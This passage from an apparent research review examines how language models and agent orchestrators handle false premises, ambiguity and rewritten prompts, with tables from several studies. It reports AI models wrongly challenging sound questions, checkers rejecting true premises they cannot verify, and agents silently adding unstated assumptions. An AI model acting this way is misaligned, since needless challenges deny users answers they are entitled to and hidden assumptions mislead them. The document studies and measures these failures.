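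Guo and colleagues tried a version of this on EchoMist. GPT-4 split each query into claims and wrote a web search for each, and the answering model received a summary of the results. In a simpler method, the model first judged whether the query contained misinformation and, if so, got a warning in its system prompt. GPT-4's results improved by 15.7 percent with the searches and 13.4 percent with the warning, but most responses still scored 1 or 2 out of 5. They report that performance on queries with true premises stayed reasonable with both methods, but a larger study found a much bigger drop.

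### The cost on ordinary questions

*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compares plain answering with nine alternatives. Three list the question's premises and check them. The basic version follows the steps above, Question to Statement first turns the question into a statement, and PreWoMe also has the model write itself feedback and a plan for the answer. Self-Dual-Critique tells the model to look for errors before answering, and FP Identification first asks it to answer yes or no to whether the question contains a false assumption. Two use system prompts rewritten automatically by a program called GEPA, one to do well on false-premise questions alone and the other on questions with and without false premises. The remaining two change the model itself, one by further training and the other by disabling some of its components.

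They tested Gemini 3 Flash and four small open models on CREPE, (QA)², Syn-QA² (artificial questions) and Cancer-Myth (questions about cancer that a language model wrote and experts checked). The table shows Gemini's results on Cancer-Myth without retrieved passages, for 100 questions of each kind. Gemini also scored the answers from 1 to 5. "Corrected" means the answer clearly corrected the false premise (4 or 5), and "challenged" means it wrongly disputed a sound question (1 or 2).

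| Method | False premises corrected (%) | Sound questions challenged (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answering | 29 | 0 | 4.63 |
| GEPA, both kinds | 50 | 3 | 4.65 |
| Self-Dual-Critique | 54 | 27 | 3.80 |
| List and check premises | 57 | 32 | 3.80 |
| Question to Statement | 84 | 42 | 3.59 |
| PreWoMe | 88 | 38 | 3.75 |
| FP Identification | 92 | 95 | 1.66 |
| GEPA, false premises only | 97 | 75 | 2.86 |

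The last column is a weighted average, calculated from the paper's score distributions, in which false-premise questions count for 13 percent. Wang and colleagues found that share among 100 WildChat questions they labelled by hand. Because the sample is small, the true share could be between about 8 and 21 percent.

Every method corrected more false premises than plain answering did, but also challenged more sound questions. FP Identification did worst on sound questions, partly because its design gives the model little chance to reconsider. Once the model answers "yes", the next prompt states that the question contains a false assumption and asks for an explanation.

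Wang and colleagues conclude that plain answering works best overall at a realistic share of false premises. In this table, GEPA tuned on both kinds of question does equally well, but on CREPE the same kind of tuning lowered Gemini's combined score from 4.85 to about 4.56. Listing and checking premises barely helped on CREPE, where Gemini corrected 72 percent of false premises with the method and 71 percent without it.

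A version of Qwen2.5 7B given further training for Cancer-Myth had the most extreme result, challenging every sound question in the test. In its training data, the questions with false premises were about cancer, while the sound ones came from a general science set, so the model may simply have learned that questions about cancer are wrong.

The combined score weights a needless challenge and a missed falsehood equally. Listing and checking premises raised Gemini's average score on false-premise questions by 1.11 points and lowered it on sound ones by 1.13. With equal weights, the method therefore improves results overall only if more than about half of all questions have false premises. If 13 percent do, a missed falsehood must be about seven times as harmful as a needless challenge for the method to help. That may be true of some medical questions, but it is very unlikely to be true of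 questions about when a television series started.

### When most warnings are wrong

False premises are uncommon, so even a fairly accurate checker can give more wrong warnings than right ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5 percent of questions have a false premise, that a checker catches 80 percent of these, and that it wrongly rejects 10 percent of true premises. Each question has one premise. Of 1,000 questions, 50 have a false premise, and the checker correctly warns about 40 of them. The other 950 are sound, and the checker wrongly warns about 95. In general:

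share of warnings that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of questions with a false premise, s is the share of those the checker catches, and f is the share of true premises it rejects. In the example, only 40 of 135 warnings (30 percent) are right. For half of them to be right, f would have to fall from 10 to about 4 percent.

Real questions often have several premises, which makes the problem worse. If a checker has an independent 10 percent chance of rejecting each true premise, it will challenge about 34 percent of sound questions with four premises.

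Checking only the premises that software added could make a larger share of the warnings correct, because added premises may be false more often than users' own. If 30 percent of 1,000 added premises were false (another invented figure), the same checker would give 240 correct warnings and 70 wrong ones.

### Why checkers reject true premises

To find out where the wrong challenges came from, Wang and colleagues skipped the listing step and gave fact-checkers the correct premises for each question. The table shows how often the checkers labelled these premises correctly.

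| Checker and evidence | Cancer-Myth, false (%) | Cancer-Myth, true (%) | Syn-QA², false (%) | Syn-QA², true (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, none | 93 | 33 | 92 | 74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, four passages | 95 | 27 | 95 | 68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 96 | 31 | 94 | 76 |
| Llama 3 8B, four passages | 94 | 42 | 95 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, four passages | 97 | 13 | 97 | 32 |

The checkers rejected nearly all the false premises but also most of the true ones, except for Gemini on Syn-QA². MiniCheck, a model built for fact-checking, accepted only about a tenth of the true premises on Cancer-Myth. Letting Gemini reason for longer usually made it reject more true premises. Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkers reject whatever they cannot verify.

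The test's design probably contributed. The prompt allowed only "true" or "false", so a checker without enough evidence could not report that. But *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that offering "Unknown" as an answer to true-or-false questions sharply increased how often models chose not to answer. Without that option, the models answered most of those questions correctly.

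Some of the true premises were also hard to judge out of context. One man asking about surrogacy says that an oncologist strongly recommended that his pregnant wife, who has breast cancer, end the pregnancy. The researchers recorded the premise that doctors recommend ending a pregnancy for breast cancer treatment. A checker given only this general claim might reasonably reject it, even though the man's account may be accurate.

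The fact-checker accounts for only some of the method's failures. Without passages, Gemini rejected 93 percent of Cancer-Myth's false premises when given the correct list of premises, but the full method corrected only 57 percent. The listing step probably missed many of the rest.

A checker that rejects what it cannot prove would also reject correct details about the user. For example, no web page can confirm that someone has Excel 2016.

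### An instruction that backfired

A simpler approach is to tell the answering model to look for false premises itself. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 120 false-premise questions and 120 sound ones from CREPE. With an ordinary prompt, the model did not explicitly contest any false premises. When instructed to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it contested 74 percent of the false premises but also 57 percent of the sound questions. For example, it wrongly objected that "Neosporin is not an antibiotic". Qwen2.5 7B contested 76 percent of false premises and 78 percent of sound questions, so it did not distinguish between the two.

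The models' internal activations were a better guide. The study trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads those activations, to recognise false premises. Across five models, its AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.73 (0.5 is no better than guessing). When Llama received the instruction only for the 35 percent of questions that the probe rated most likely to contain a false premise, it contested 42 percent of false premises and 14 percent of sound questions. When the same number of questions was chosen at random, it contested 26 percent of false premises and 20 percent of sound questions.

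According to the paper, the probe roughly tripled the precision of the challenges. But if precision means the share of challenges that were right, it rose only from about 56 to 75 percent in this test, where half the questions had false premises. If only 5 percent of questions had false premises, precision with the probe would be about 14 percent. An automated check found a correct objection in only 47 percent of the responses Llama gave to false premises under the instruction, and in 61 percent of Qwen's.

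All five models had at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may follow such an instruction more sensibly. A probe also needs access to the model's internals, which developers who use a commercial model over the internet usually don't have.

### Asking the user

When a premise is about what the user wants, the user is the best person to check it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested whether models ask the user. They gave ten older models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" could refer to the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film. In one test, the models judged whether each question was ambiguous. In another, they simply answered it, with or without Wikipedia passages. The table gives results for five of the models.

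| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous (%) | Called clear questions ambiguous (%) | Asked about ambiguous questions, no passages (%) | Asked, with passages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

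Su and Cardie describe a real gap between recognising ambiguity and acting on it, but the models did not recognise ambiguity reliably. Most of them also labelled many clear questions ambiguous, and Qwen2.5 14B did so almost as often as it did for ambiguous ones. A system that asked the user whenever one of these models labelled a question ambiguous would ask many needless questions.

The models may have asked so rarely partly because the researchers told them to answer the questions. That instruction is a weaker explanation for the effect of the passages, because the task was the same with and without them. Passages made the answers more accurate, but they reduced the share of ambiguous questions that GPT-4o recognised from 80 to 62 percent. They seemed to act as a sign that the question was answerable. A system that searches before deciding whether to ask will therefore probably ask too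 rarely. ChatGPT's deep research avoids this by asking before it starts.

People also often guess instead of asking. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), people worked in pairs on a building task, with one giving instructions and the other building. The builders seldom asked about ambiguous wording. One builder acted on the phrase "the same thing" without asking what it meant, and much of the work then had to be mirrored. A language model given an ambiguous instruction from the same task asked which of two meanings was intended.

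Whether a question is worth asking depends on the cost of a wrong guess. If q is the probability that the guess is wrong, L is the time a wrong guess wastes and c is the time it takes to answer the question, asking saves time on average when:

q × L > c

Suppose the user takes 10 seconds to answer a question. If a wrong guess would waste 20 minutes of research, asking is worthwhile even when the guess has only a 1 percent chance of being wrong. If the user could correct a restaurant search in 15 seconds, asking is worthwhile only when the guess would be wrong more than two-thirds of the time. These figures are also illustrative, and the rule only helps if the software knows which detail it is guessing.

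### Passing on the original request

Software can send the user's exact words along with the rewritten version. In *AOrchestra* (2026), an orchestrator creates sub-agents, and each sub-agent's prompt contains the orchestrator's version of the task followed by the "Original Question (for reference)". If GPT-5's executor had also received the user's original list of titles, it could have seen that the user never called "The Night We Met" a song.

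No published test appears to isolate the effect of including the user's original request. The closest evidence is Hu and Ramachandran's experiment, in which the larger sub-agents almost always ignored an outdated conclusion when they also had a correct one. But the correct note in that experiment stated the answer, while a user's original request may only show that a detail is missing. AOrchestra also prompts the sub-agent to focus on the orchestrator's version, which may make it less likely to question that version.

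Copying text also protects against losing details. Srivastava and colleagues note that, in the builds that lost the name of an input field, the orchestrator's guidance called for "clear, specific task descriptions" and relevant context, but not a word-for-word copy of the interface. If the software had copied the specification automatically, the sub-agent would have had the name.

Passing along the original adds little text for a short question but can add a lot for a long conversation, especially if every sub-agent gets a copy. The original may also contain things a sub-agent should not see, such as a reviewer's private tests. Orchestrators do not yet reliably choose what to share. Sun and colleagues found that, in one type of team in the PerspectiveGap benchmark, models sent each of two hand-off instructions to the wrong role about a quarter of the time. They conclude that engineers still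 have to inspect and repair the prompts.

### Marking the added words

A program can mark additions by comparing the rewrite with the original, but it will also mark paraphrases that add no claim. Another approach is to make the rewriter quote the user. The hand-off format in *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) requires an orchestrator to list each mandatory requirement with an exact quotation from the user's request. Ordinary software can check that the quotation appears there, without a second model. If a rewriter had to do this for every premise, it could not find a quotation for "I have Excel 2016" unless the user had mentioned the program. It could still attach a real quotation to a claim that doesn't follow from it, so the check catches invented details more reliably than misreadings.

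Nobody seems to have tested whether such labels make an answering model rely less on false injected premises. Tagging doubtful claims made answers worse in Li, Hua and colleagues' tests of summaries, though a hedged label might make the model more careful. According to *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, expressing uncertainty in a query can also make models less likely to answer. A label such as "not stated by the user" may be safer than "possibly false", because it records where the words came from without suggesting that they are wrong.

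### Showing the rewrite to the user

A user can immediately spot a wrong premise about their own diet or budget. But if a rewriter adds a claim about a metformin ban, a user who has never heard of such a ban cannot easily tell whether the claim is true.

Most of the evidence on whether people catch such errors comes from interviews, such as those in which farmers corrected some suggested answers but not others. Users who skim a rewritten paragraph may likewise miss a premise implied by its wording. A short list of assumptions, such as "Assuming: Excel 2016", would be easier to check than the whole prompt. Sarkar and colleagues' rewriter already produced such a list, though only the researchers saw it.

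The main drawback of asking users is that it takes their attention. If software asked for approval before every search, people would soon approve without reading. It could instead show its assumptions while it works, let the user interrupt, and require approval only before long or expensive tasks. An orchestrator that writes dozens of requests for sub-agents could show only the details it added that would change the result.

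### Leaving unknown details open

The rewriter can also leave out details it has no information about. This keeps it from adding false ones, but the missing details must still be supplied. Wen and colleagues' research agents usually supplied them without saying so. Ren and colleagues count an unchanged query as a failure when the search needed a rewrite.

Telling orchestrators to avoid assumptions would also remove helpful ones, and models might not follow the instruction. When Stojanovska and colleagues told agents not to repeat equivalent searches, the share of follow-up searches that were repeats fell only from 19.4 to 17.7 percent for Qwen and rose from 4.4 to 6.6 percent for GPT-5. Avoiding repeated searches should be easier than avoiding assumptions, since the agent has a record of its earlier searches but may not detect its own assumptions.

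An orchestrator could keep a useful guess without committing to it by requesting both the release year of "The Night We Met" and a list of works with that title from the executor. The executor would then have a reason to report both the song and the novel. This takes more searches and makes the answer longer, and the orchestrator still has to choose between the two works or ask the user which one they meant.
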